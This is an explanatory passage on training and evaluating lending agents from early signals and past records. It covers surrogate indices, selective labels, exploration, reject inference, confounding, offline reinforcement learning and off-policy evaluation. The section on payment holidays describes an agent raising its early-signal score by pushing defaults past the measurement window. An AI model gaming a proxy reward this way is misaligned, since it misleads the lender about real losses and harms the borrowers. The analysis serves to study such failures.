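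Besides Prentice's condition, the calculation requires a fair comparison between borrowers who got the reminder and those who didn't, which the random choice provides. The link between the signal and the outcome must also be the same for new borrowers as for old ones. It might not be if the records come from a boom and the new loans run into a recession.

Prentice's condition can fail even if an action's whole effect passes through the signal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this happens when an unrecorded factor affects both the signal and the final outcome. In the reminder example, a steady job could be such a factor. Past borrowers who made their first payment may have done better partly because more of them had steady jobs, which a reminder doesn't change. If employment explains half of the difference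 between earning 90 and losing 300, the reminder is worth only 7.80.

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains that using many signals together makes it more plausible that they capture the action's whole effect. A lender might combine the first three payments, the account balance and new borrowing elsewhere, but these may still not account for the steady job.

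The index has nevertheless done well in some practical tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared decisions based on the index with decisions based on two-month results for experiments at Netflix. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed on the two-month results. The index identified 65% of all the changes that passed on the two-month results.

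*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) is closer to training an agent, because it used the signals to learn a policy for choosing which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue, without an index, did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. These results suggest that a lender should at least convert early signals into predicted final outcomes before using them as a reward. But no one at Netflix was training an agent to raise the index, and such training would favor actions that raise it even if they break the link between signal and outcome.

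### A default pushed past the measurement window

Payment holidays can break that link. In the collections example, 30 of the 100 borrowers in difficulty reach 90 days in arrears when staff negotiate with them. Suppose the lender's eventual loss of 18,000 comes from writing off 25 of those 30 loans and 5 of the other 70, at 600 each.

The lender calculates from these records that a borrower who stays out of serious arrears has a 5-in-70 chance of a later write-off. The agent then gives all 100 borrowers a three-month payment holiday. A borrower who would have stopped paying in month 4 and reached 90 days of arrears in month 7 owes nothing until month 7, and reaches 90 days in month 10 instead. If the score covers only the first eight months, it includes none of these arrears. The index predicts about seven write-offs and a loss of roughly 4,300, so the holidays appear to save 13,700. In fact,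 40 loans are written off and the lender loses 24,000.

This violates Prentice's condition. Among borrowers with no serious arrears after eight months, the chance of a write-off is 7% without a holiday and 40% with one, so the action still predicts the outcome even when the lender knows the signal. The signal has improved while the outcome has worsened, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

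A payment holiday can be the right decision for a borrower who has lost a month's wages and will soon be earning again, but within the window this borrower looks just like one who will never repay. A longer window would help only until the agent learned to grant a second holiday. The lender would do better to start the window when the holiday ends, or to treat "up to date" and "on holiday" as different signals. It could also grant holidays to some borrowers at random, follow them until their loans end, and update the index with the results. That test takes as long as the loans do, so the lender can't confirm in advance that the early signal is safe to use for a new kind of action.

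Early defaults can also be a misleading signal when borrowers must start repaying early. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) cites work on microfinance by Field and colleagues, who found that this requirement can reduce early defaults at the expense of long-run profits.

### Loan officers who were paid later

People who make lending decisions often have incentives much like an agent's reward. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper had about 200 experienced loan officers from banks in India judge real small-business loan applications. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out and could pay the officers by results straight away. The researchers required nine months of repayment history, which was enough to identify most bad loans because more than 90% of defaults on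 such loans came in the first five months.

The officers made 14,675 decisions under randomly assigned pay contracts. The table gives the payments in rupees, the rule that would earn the most on each loan considered separately, and the share of loans that officers approved when payment was immediate.

| Contract | Loan performs | Loan defaults | Officer declines | Best-paying rule | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
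| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | Approve if p is below 50% | 72% |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | Approve if p is below 33% | 69% |
| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | Approve everything | 84% |

The high-powered contract raised the bank's profit by about $150 to $175 per approved loan compared with the baseline. Officers on the origination bonus approved more loans, both good and bad. They also gave applications risk ratings that were about 0.15 standard deviations better, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which officer judged which loan.

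In some sessions, Cole and colleagues delayed the payments by 90 days. To measure effort, they also charged some officers a small fee for each extra section of a loan file they opened. With immediate payment, officers on the high-powered contract opened 0.35 more sections per loan than officers on the baseline contract. With delayed payment, they opened 0.27 fewer than the baseline. The delay also seemed to reduce the harm from the origination bonus. Loans approved under the bonus made $166 less than baseline loans when the bonus was immediate and $55 less when it was delayed, although this improvement was only marginally significant.

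### Examiners judged on early defaults

The officers in India knew that the loans were old ones, whereas Dobbie and colleagues studied live decisions at a British lender that made small, short loans at annual interest rates of around 600%. Its examiners earned a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The lender had a practical reason to leave long-run profits out of the bonus, as 62% of examiners left within six months.

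But most of the money came later, when customers in good standing could top up their loans. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

The study covers 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners. Branches assigned applicants to examiners in rotation, so chance decided whether an applicant got a lenient or a strict one. Dobbie and colleagues used this to estimate the profit on marginal applicants, those whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would not. If examiners were maximising long-run profit, marginal applicants from every group should be equally profitable. Marginal native-born applicants earned the lender £197, while marginal immigrant applicants earned it £570 more than that. Marginal older applicants earned £348 more than marginal younger ones, so the examiners were turning away profitable older customers as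 well as profitable immigrants.

On early default, the measure that affected their bonus, the examiners treated the groups equally. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to default early than others with the same long-run profit, perhaps because they had less cash to fall back on. Dobbie and colleagues describe this with a simple model. An examiner approves an applicant from group g if

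expected long-run profit ≥ t / (b × β_g)

where t is the examiner's cost of approving a loan, b is the strength of the bonus, and β_g is how strongly long-run profit shows up in the early results for that group. If t / b is 100, a group with β = 1 needs an expected profit of 100 and a group with β = 0.5 needs 200. The examiner in this model has no prejudice and makes no errors.

Dobbie and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on the lender's data. A rule that minimised early defaults produced decisions very similar to the examiners'. A rule that ranked applicants by predicted long-run profit would have earned the lender 61% more per marginal applicant and 21% more over all applicants.

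### From loan officers to trained agents

The British result should carry over well to a reinforcement learning agent. It follows from the measure that determines the bonus, and the only assumption about the decision-maker is that they try to maximise that bonus, as an agent is trained to do. The examiners' decisions closely matched the rule that minimised early defaults, which supports this, although that rule came from supervised learning. Removing nationality and age from the agent's state wouldn't necessarily help, because other facts about an applicant can reveal the same difference in early defaults.

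The lender's reason for using a short-run bonus applies less to software. Unlike an employee, an agent won't resign after six months, so the lender can keep updating it as long-run profits come in. The lender still has to decide how to score the agent until then.

Officers on the origination bonus in the Indian study could have earned the most by approving everything, yet they declined 16% of the loans. Cole and colleagues found signs that concern for their careers and reputations made officers work harder than their pay alone would justify. An agent has no such concerns unless its designers put them into the reward. An agent trained well on the same bonus would approve every application, so the officers' behaviour probably understates the damage this reward would do.

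The effect of the 90-day delay is harder to apply to an agent, because its designers choose its discount factor, whereas officers have their own degree of impatience. With a monthly γ of 0.95, a three-month delay reduces the value of every reward by 14%, which doesn't change which loans are worth approving unless the agent also has immediate costs. A credit report that costs 3 and improves the expected reward by 3.30 is worth buying if the reward is immediate, but not if it comes three months later and counts as 2.83. The officers also knew from the start what they would be paid for and when. An agent has to learn from its own experience which decisions led to which delayed rewards, so delay can lead it to a worse policy even when the discount factor is right.

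## Outcomes seen only for loans that were granted

A lender eventually learns how every loan it made turned out, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Outcomes recorded only after one of the possible decisions are called selective labels. Pacchiano and colleagues call the task of learning whom to lend to under this restriction the "bank loan problem". In their version, the reward is 1 for a repaid loan, -1 for a default and 0 for a refusal.

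Waiting doesn't reveal how rejected loans would have turned out, though it does reveal outcomes that are only delayed. This problem, known as selective labels, also differs from confounding, where the outcomes are recorded but are misleading about the decision's effect. If loan officers gave larger loans to customers they knew to be reliable, the records would make large loans look safer than they are.

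This problem is less severe in trading, because a desk that turns down a trade can still watch the price. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) does this for rejected trades on decentralised exchanges. The later price only approximates the missing outcome, since the trade itself might have moved the price.

### A refusal that confirms itself

Suppose a group of applicants has a true default rate of 15%. On the loan of 1,000 described earlier, which earns 150 or loses 600, the lender breaks even at 20%, so lending to this group earns an average of 37.50 a loan. The lender makes five trial loans and gives up on the group if two or more default. The probability of that is

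1 − 0.85⁵ − 5 × 0.15 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.16

The lender therefore stops lending to about one in six such groups. For as long as it refuses a group, its records show a default rate of at least 40% for that group. If 100 people from the group apply each month, the lender gives up 3,750 a month, which doesn't appear in its accounts.

The lender eventually corrects the opposite mistake, accepting a bad group, because it keeps lending to that group and sees the defaults mount up. A group with a true default rate of 25% has a 63% chance of passing the same test. A longer trial makes the lender less likely to abandon a good group. If it makes 100 loans and gives up only after more than 20 defaults, it abandons the good group about 7% of the time, but it also makes many more loans to groups that turn out to be bad.

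Sometimes the ordinary flow of applicants is varied enough for an agent to learn without deliberate exploration. When Kiatsupaibul and colleagues simulated a single type of borrower with a new pool of applicants each round, the purely exploiting agent beat both agents that explored deliberately. But when they simulated four groups with different default patterns, the purely exploiting agent settled too early on a poor group and fell behind.

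### Approving some applicants at random

The simplest remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the policy would refuse. Suppose the lender has recorded two defaults in five loans to the abandoned group, and now approves five of the group's 100 applicants each month. If the true default rate is 15%, the recorded rate would fall to 20% on average after about 20 more loans, which would take four months and earn about 750. If the true rate is 40%, those 20 loans would lose about 3,000.

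*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits the losses by capping both how often the lender explores and how far below its usual threshold it goes. It also suggests testing applicants with micro-loans or low card limits. On the same terms, a loan of 100 to someone with a 40% chance of default loses 15 on average, compared with 150 for a loan of 1,000. But a small loan is less informative, because a person may repay 100 on time and still default on 1,000.

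Making some choices at random can reduce a policy's performance only slightly. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated debt-collection environment, tested a policy with and without 8% random exploration over nine months, using 20 populations of a million borrowers, and found that exploration lowered its score by about 0.5%. The comparison didn't cover the effect on the cash finally collected, and a badly chosen way of pursuing a debt probably costs less than a badly chosen loan.

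### Optimistic estimates

Random approval spends as much on applicants whose group has already defaulted hundreds of times as on those the lender has barely tried. Pacchiano and colleagues' method, PLOT, directs the trial loans towards the less familiar ones. In each round, the agent:

1. trains a neural network on the outcomes of all the loans made so far;
2. picks a random share of the new applicants whom this network would refuse;
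3. adds them to the data with an invented outcome, "repaid", and trains a copy of the network on the result;
4. lends to the applicants whom the copy expects to repay, and keeps only their real outcomes.

To see why this works, suppose the model uses each group's average default rate, and six people from the abandoned group are among those picked. Adding six invented repayments changes the group's record from two defaults in five loans to two in eleven, or 18%, so the agent approves the six applicants. If the group had 20 defaults in 50 loans, the same six repayments would lower the rate only from 40% to 36%, and the agent would refuse them. Mistaken approvals produce real defaults, which soon outweigh the invented repayments.

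Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT on three public datasets, none of which contains loans. The tasks were to pick out people earning over $50,000, customers who responded to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. Over 2,000 rounds, PLOT matched or beat an agent that never explored, one that explored at random, and a leading method that adds a bonus for uncertainty. When PLOT reconsidered cases that the basic network had rejected, it was three to five times as likely to accept a good case as a bad one.

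They also prove that PLOT's regret stays small, but the proof requires every applicant's chance of repayment to be clearly above or clearly below break-even. Many applicants are close to break-even, and lenders most need to learn about them. The proof also assumes that people with the same characteristics keep repaying at the same rate, which would not hold in a recession.

### Deciding when to give up

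How many losses should a lender accept before it abandons a group? Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, solves this exactly for applicants who all look alike. Let n be the number of outcomes seen so far, q the share repaid, and c the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even. The value of being able to go on lending is

V(n, q) = max{ q − c + γ[ q V(n+1, (nq+1)/(n+1)) + (1−q) V(n+1, nq/(n+1)) ], 0 }

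The term q − c is the expected reward from the next loan. The square brackets hold the value of continuing after a repayment or after a default, each weighted by its probability. If the total is negative, the lender should stop lending. It then learns nothing new, so it never resumes.

Wei computes the solution for c = 0.8, which fits the loan of 1,000 if one unit of reward is worth 750. After two defaults in five loans, q is 0.6, and the next loan loses 150 on average. But five loans are weak evidence, and in Wei's model there is still an 18% chance that the group's true default rate is below 20%. Whether to continue depends on how much the lender values future applicants. With a γ of 0.99 per applicant, learning the true rate immediately would be worth about 970, and by the formula the lender should make more trial loans. With a γ of 0.95, it would be worth only about 195, and the lender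 should stop lending to the group.

The best policy is more lenient early on and approaches the ordinary break-even rule as evidence accumulates. The lender can still permanently abandon a good group, because at some point further trials cost more than they are expected to bring in. If the lender instead maximises its long-run average reward, with no discounting, Wei proves that it should never stop completely.

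The discounted policy uses no lottery, so it avoids the objection that chance shouldn't decide who gets a loan. Wei notes that it creates a "sequence unfairness" instead, since early applicants get the benefit of the doubt and identical later ones may not. The method also needs extending before it can handle applicants who differ in many ways. If applicants fall into a few distinct groups, a lender could run a separate copy for each.

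### Filling in the missing outcomes

Reject inference tries to avoid trial loans by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. Most versions rely on the assumption that outcomes are "missing at random", which Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, write as

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X)

where a records whether the lender approved the application, X is the recorded information about the applicant, and y is whether they would default. In words, among applicants who look the same on record, those who would default are no more likely to be refused than those who would repay.

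Suppose an officer approves 60 of 100 applicants with identical records, and six of the 60 default. The assumption implies that four of the other 40 would have defaulted. If the officer turned those 40 away because of something in the interview that nobody wrote down, the true number might be 12. The lender's data would look the same either way, so the lender can't use them to test the assumption. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Crook and Banasik tested such a correction in 2004 and found that it worked only under narrow conditions.

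Without some assumption, the data may reveal very little. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled the applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub granted 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. The default rate if everyone had received a loan could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 89%. LendingClub also required a credit score of at least 660, so none of its loans show how people with lower scores would repay. To get exact answers, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs a further condition called overlap, which means that every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. Random approvals would guarantee this.

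Kozodoi and colleagues could check reject inference against real outcomes because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applications in Spain at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved normally. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, which suggests that roughly three quarters or more of those it refused would have fallen that far behind.

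The researchers trained models using nine methods of correcting for the missing outcomes and tested them on the random sample. Only four methods did better overall than ignoring refused applicants. For each model, the table shows the share of loans that went bad among those it would have approved, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | Approved loans that went bad |
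|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 22.1% |

Their method discards the refused applicants who are most and least like the accepted ones. A simple model then labels only the remaining refused applicants it is most confident about, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. In simulations, this recovered about a quarter of the performance lost because of the missing outcomes. An older method that models the approval decision did better than theirs when people overrode more than 20% of the automatic decisions using information hidden from the model.

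Missing outcomes also make a bad model hard to recognise. In one simulation, testing a model only on granted loans suggested that 1.4% of its approvals would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. A lender that relied on the first figure could keep expanding its lending for some time before it noticed the error. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that better testing offers more than reject inference. They estimate that using better testing to choose an acceptance rate would raise a lender's profits by about 8%.

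### Refused applicants who were given loans

Karlan and Zinman ran the best-known experiment with refused applicants in South Africa in late 2004 (*Expanding Credit Access*, 2008; published in a journal in 2010). They worked with a lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan in the experiment was $127. The lender's managers suspected that branch staff were too strict.

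About 3,000 new applicants came to eight branches over two months. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them, rejected 705 as clearly unsuitable, and classed 787 as marginal rejections. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve. Each marginal applicant had a 50% or 25% chance of selection, depending on credit score. The officers' pay depended partly on how loans performed, and they gave loans to only 172 of the 325.

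| | Marginal loans | Ordinary loans |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Profit per loan, after staff costs | 201 rand ($32) | 284 rand ($45) |

The managers were right that their staff were turning away profitable borrowers. The difference in profit between the two kinds of loan was not statistically significant. Among applicants with low credit scores, the marginal loans were repaid more often (75.3% compared with 69.2%), but there were only 85 such loans, so this could easily be chance.

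These results don't apply to refused applicants in general. The 705 clear rejections never had a chance of a loan, and officers turned down almost half of the marginal applicants whom the computer had selected, presumably the ones they trusted least. Both groups' outcomes are missing, as they would be in ordinary records. Monedo's random sample doesn't have this gap, which may partly explain why its results look so much worse. The two lenders also had different customers and definitions of a bad loan.

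### Who bears the cost

Monedo's 1,967 random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. The lender lost money on many of them, but it also gained information it could use for years. The borrowers fell months behind on a debt and got no such benefit. An agent rewarded only for the lender's profit would explore more than one whose reward also included the borrowers' losses.

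A trial loan doesn't always leave the borrower worse off. Karlan and Zinman surveyed 626 of the marginal applicants six to twelve months later. Those selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 6 points less likely to report hunger at home, though they also seemed more stressed. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a similar experiment in Nigeria that surveyed 1,618 people after about three months. But these averages combine people who repaid with people who didn't, so a benefit to most could hide harm to the rest. The South African borrowers were also close to approval already, so their experience is poor evidence that lending to people who will probably default is harmless.

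Refusing to explore also harms good borrowers in groups that the lender has judged too risky. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* shows in a theoretical model that a lender who never explores can set its threshold too high and accept too few people from minority groups. An agent could correct this by making more trial loans where it has little data, but it would also give more members of those groups loans they can't repay.

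US law may restrict how an agent chooses which applicants to try lending to. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can defend a practice that produces unequal outcomes as a business necessity. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), courts take this to mean that the practice must have a manifest relationship to creditworthiness, and they have rejected "market forces" as a justification. A lottery run at the same rate for everyone just below the threshold is probably easier to defend than a rule that favours applicants for the information their loans would provide. That information does not measure the applicant's own creditworthiness, though the lender could argue that it will help it judge creditworthiness later.

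## Past decisions hidden in the training data

When a lender raises some customers' card limits and leaves others alone, comparing how the two groups turn out can mislead, because the lender chose who went into each group. This problem is called confounding, in which some factor influenced both the past decision and its outcome. It is hardest to deal with when staff knew something that nobody wrote down. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that whoever made the earlier decisions may have used information that is missing from the agent's data.

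### A raise that seems to prevent defaults

Suppose a lender has 100 safe customers and 100 risky ones. Their files look identical, but the loan officers have spoken to them and know which is which. The officers raise the credit limits of 90 safe customers and 10 risky ones. A higher limit adds 5 percentage points to any customer's chance of default.

| | Limit raised | Limit left alone |
|---|---|---|
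| Safe customers | 90 people, 10% default | 10 people, 5% default |
| Risky customers | 10 people, 30% default | 90 people, 25% default |
| Everyone | 12% default | 23% default |

An agent trained on the files can learn only from the bottom row, where a raise appears to cut the default rate by 11 percentage points. It actually adds 5. If the agent's reward falls with each default, it will raise the limits of all 200 customers, and 40 will default instead of the predicted 24. Under the officers' decisions 35 defaulted, and with no raises 30 would have.

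The reward is correct here, and more data wouldn't help. Records of two million such customers would only make the estimates of 12% and 23% more precise.

If the files included each customer's type, the lender could compare customers of the same type. It would find a 5-point increase among safe customers and the same increase among risky ones. Averaging over all 200 people would give 20% with a raise and 15% without. Statisticians call this adjusting for the confounder, and it works only for recorded factors.

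### Learning without trying anything

An agent that learns only from such records is doing offline reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the example of a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants better prices without running new experiments. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent has to find the best policy it can from these records, although a different policy produced them.

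Even without confounding, ordinary Q-learning tends to learn badly from past decisions. Suppose past officers nearly always left a certain kind of customer's limit alone, sometimes raised it by 10%, and raised it by 40% in only 2% of cases. The true values of these actions are 40, 42 and 20. With so few examples of the large raise, the agent's neural network might estimate its value at 60. The agent then prefers the large raise, and bootstrapping spreads the error to its estimates for earlier decisions. An agent learning from live customers would try the large raise, get a lower return than it predicted, and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't do this because it learns only from past decisions.

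Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by lowering the estimates for actions that the new policy favours and the records seldom contain. In the simplest case, with a separate estimate for every state and action, each update gives

Q(s, a) = target − α [ π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

The target is the ordinary Q-learning estimate. π(a|s) is how often the new policy takes action a in state s, and π_β(a|s) is how often the past decision-makers took it. α sets the strength of the penalty and is not the learning rate. Officers gave the 40% raise in 2% of cases, so with α = 1 the penalty would cut the value of a policy that always gave it by 1/0.02 − 1 = 49, from 60 to 11. A policy that always left the limit alone, as officers did in 90% of cases, would lose only 0.11.

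Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the method very probably won't overestimate a policy's value. On many of their benchmark tasks, policies trained this way achieved two to five times the return of policies trained with earlier offline methods.

### Why caution about rare actions doesn't remove confounding

In the example with safe and risky customers, the officers raised half the limits, so neither action is rare. With α = 1, the penalty is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for both always raising and never raising. If each default costs 600, the value estimated from the records is −72 per customer for always raising and −138 for never raising. The penalty lowers these to −73 and −139, so the agent still raises everyone's limit.

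The true values are −120 and −90, so the supposedly cautious estimate for always raising is 47 too high. Kumar and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because they assume that the average recorded outcome of an action approaches what the action would cause. They also show that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as data accumulate. That is reasonable for errors due to scarce data, but a lender with a huge set of confounded records would relax the penalty while the bias stayed the same size.

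### Pricing car loans from old offers

*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, by Khraishi and Okhrati, applies conservative Q-learning to about 200,000 approved car loan applications from a US online lender. The data, from July 2002 to August 2004, include the interest rate offered and whether the customer took the loan, but not whether the customer repaid it. The researchers trained the agent on applications up to the end of May 2004 and tested it on 21,471 applications from the following three months.

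The state describes the application and the market. It includes the customer's credit score, the amount and length of the loan, the type of car, a competitor's rate and the prime rate, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing. The action is the interest rate to offer. The reward is

P(accept) × [ (1 − p)(payments − capital cost) − p × 0.5 × capital cost ]

where p is the probability of default, "payments" is everything the borrower would pay over the life of the loan, and "capital cost" is the same sum worked out at the prime rate. For a loan with payments of 22,000, a capital cost of 20,500 and a p of 2%, the part in square brackets is 1,265.

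The reward is calculated from a model of lending, not from actual repayments or defaults on these loans. Khraishi and Okhrati inferred p from credit scores, using another dataset that was not specific to car loans, and assumed the same 50% loss after a default for every borrower. If the true p in the example were 6%, the loan would be worth 795, but the agent's reward would still be based on a value of 1,265.

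That model also leaves out one way the interest rate can affect defaults. Khraishi and Okhrati point out that someone who has just lost a job may accept a poor rate for fear of getting no other offer. High rates can therefore attract riskier borrowers (adverse selection), but p in the reward doesn't change with the rate. An agent could raise rates and attract worse borrowers without its reward reflecting the extra defaults. The trained agent lowered the average rate from 6.8% to 5.9%, so the model may have understated its profit in this case.

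The researchers compared the agent with the lender's original prices and with profit-based pricing, a common method that fits a curve for the chance of acceptance at each rate and picks the most profitable rate. No customer received the new offers, so the researchers used another acceptance curve to predict the replies. By this estimate, the agent raised expected profit by 21%, and profit-based pricing raised it by 34%. The agent's rates differed from the originals by less than 15% on average, compared with 24% for profit-based pricing.

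The 34% gain overstates the benefit of profit-based pricing because the same type of curve was used both to set the prices and to score them. When Khraishi and Okhrati scored the policies with other plausible curves, profit-based pricing ranged from a 7% loss to the original 34% gain, with an average gain of 12.6%. The agent's gain ranged from 5% to 24%, with an average of 13%. The averages were nearly the same, so the agent's advantage was its narrower range. The agent needed the conservative penalty, since its prices swung widely and its performance collapsed when the penalty was close to zero.

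They then replaced the Californian customers' replies with simulated ones, so the best possible return was known. The table shows what share of that return each policy earned.

| How simulated customers respond to rates | Original prices | Agent | Profit-based pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As profit-based pricing assumes | 74.5% | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Price sensitivity varies with each recorded feature | 72.6% | 87.2% | 95.2% |
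| Differently in each customer segment | 57.4% | 86.1% | 83.4% |
| Differently in the test period | 88.1% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| According to a neural network | 76.9% | 84.0% | 83.1% |

The agent does slightly better when the assumed curve is badly wrong, and clearly worse when it is right or nearly right. But the simulated replies depend only on facts available to the agent, so the tests cover mistaken assumptions about demand but not confounding, which could be present in the real data. Khraishi and Okhrati found no information on how the lender had set its rates.

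They also treat the applications as one long sequence, so that a price set today could affect later applicants. But their evaluation doesn't model such effects, so it can't show whether planning ahead increased earnings.

### One set of sales, two best prices

Two earlier studies of the same car loans reported larger gains. According to Khraishi and Okhrati, Phillips and colleagues estimated a 38% increase in revenue, and Ban and Keskin estimated a 47% increase. Both figures depend heavily on the demand curve the researchers assumed, and Ban and Keskin's reward left out credit risk and the cost of capital.

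A demand curve can fit past sales perfectly and still recommend the wrong price. Bertsimas and Kallus (2016) show this in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* with the example of a university shop that buys hoodies for $19 and has sold them for $20 on some days and $28 on others. It sold an average of 1.11 a day at $20 and 0.11 a day at $28. If the days were otherwise alike, $20 is the better price, with a daily profit of $1.11 against $1.00.

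But perhaps the shop tended to cut its price on days with big home games, when more people wanted a top at any given price. In Bertsimas and Kallus's version, charging $28 every day would earn $1.36 and charging $20 would earn $1.07. Both stories match the sales records exactly, so more data of the same kind could not show which is true. To find out, the shop would have to know which days had games, or set its prices at random for a while.

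A biased curve can still lead to a good price, because only the final price matters. Bertsimas and Kallus prove that if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and confounding distorts the curve by at most a fraction γ of the largest possible demand, then the chosen price earns at least

1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the best possible profit. With γ = 1% that is about 96%, and with γ = 10% it is about 46%. The lender can't normally estimate γ from its records.

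They then tested pricing methods on the car-loan data, split into 16 groups by credit score, loan length and date. Within each group, a standard curve (logistic regression) and a more flexible curve predicted acceptance from the interest rate alone. The standard curve produced rates that were detectably less profitable than the best available in 9 groups, and the flexible curve did so in 13. Bertsimas and Kallus's own method, which also adjusts for details such as the exact credit score and loan amount, fell detectably short in only 2. On average it recovered 36% of the profit lost by the standard curve and 70% of that lost by the flexible one. The flexible curve apparently did worse because it more closely matched how acceptance varied with past rates, which differs from how changing a rate would affect acceptance.

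This is good evidence that confounding matters in real loan pricing. It doesn't show that adjustment removed all the confounding, because the test relies on the recorded details covering everything that influenced both the rate and the customer's reply. The test also measured profit as the interest rate minus 2%, with no allowance for individual defaults.

### Judging a new policy by old decisions

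A lender would like to know how a trained agent will perform before letting it make decisions. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records made under a different policy. The main technique is importance weighting, which counts each recorded outcome more heavily if the new policy would take that action more often than the old one did:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ [ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_β(aᵢ|xᵢ) ] rᵢ

Here n is the number of records, xᵢ is what the lender recorded about customer i, aᵢ is the action taken and rᵢ is the outcome.

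Suppose the lender wants to estimate the default rate if all of the same 200 safe and risky customers got a raise. First assume that the files show each customer's type. Officers gave raises to 90% of safe customers, so each of the 9 defaults among safe customers who got raises counts as 1/0.9, for a total of 10. They gave raises to 10% of risky customers, so each of the 3 defaults among risky customers who got raises counts as 10, for a total of 30. The estimate is 40 defaults out of 200 customers, or 20%, which is correct. One more default among the 10 risky customers who got raises would have moved it to 25%, so the estimate can depend heavily on a few unusual cases.

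If the files don't show the type, the lender knows only that half of all customers got a raise, so its weights can't correct for the difference between types. It counts each of the 12 defaults as 2 and estimates 24 defaults out of 200, or 12%.

For a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If officers agreed with the new policy 90% of the time each month, only 8% of customers would have a 24-month history that matches it throughout, and each of those histories would get a weight of 12.5. At 50% agreement, about one history in 17 million would match.

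Several evaluation methods can give a lender the same wrong answer, as the simulated debt collections in *JUBILEE* show. In this simulation, collectors send more visits to borrowers with hidden payment problems, so visits look less effective than they are. Five methods that use the same coarse categories agreed to within $0.30 a decision on the value of visiting everyone, yet in the main comparison such methods underestimated it by about a fifth. They agreed because they are algebraically nearly the same calculation. More flexible models that used 15 recorded facts about each loan and borrower made an error of similar size.

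The error could also change which policy was chosen. Visits collected the most cash of the four policies, before the cost of visiting, but when hidden factors were at work, the methods based on ordinary records nearly always failed to choose them. Estimates from random decisions avoided the large error, for the same reason that random approvals give a lender clean data. But their uncertainty ranges were about three times as wide, because only about 1,300 to 1,450 of some 59,000 random decisions matched any given policy.

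### Limiting the damage from unseen factors

A lender that can't measure a hidden factor can still ask how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. A common measure of this strength is Γ. Among customers with identical files, the odds that one got a raise are at most Γ times the odds for any other. A Γ of 1 means hidden factors had no influence on who got a raise.

With Γ = 2 in the example, the default rate could be anywhere from 9% to 17% if everyone gets a raise, and from 18% to 30% if nobody does. Raises still wrongly seem safer. The ranges begin to overlap at a Γ of about 2.2, so a lender who thinks officers' private knowledge might matter more than this should distrust the result. The odds of getting a raise were in fact 9 to 1 for safe customers and 1 to 9 for risky ones, which gives a Γ of 81. At that level the ranges are 6% to 52% with raises and 12% to 60% without. They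 contain the true values but overlap too much to show the lender which policy is safer.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) builds this kind of caution into training with a method that searches for a policy that improves on a baseline, such as current practice, even if a hidden factor distorts the data as badly as an assumed limit allows. With enough data, the policy should do no worse than the baseline, provided that the factor's true strength is within that limit. Kallus and Zhou tested the method on medical data from a clinical trial and an observational study that had run in parallel. When checked against the trial, policies learned from the observational study in the usual way did harm, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

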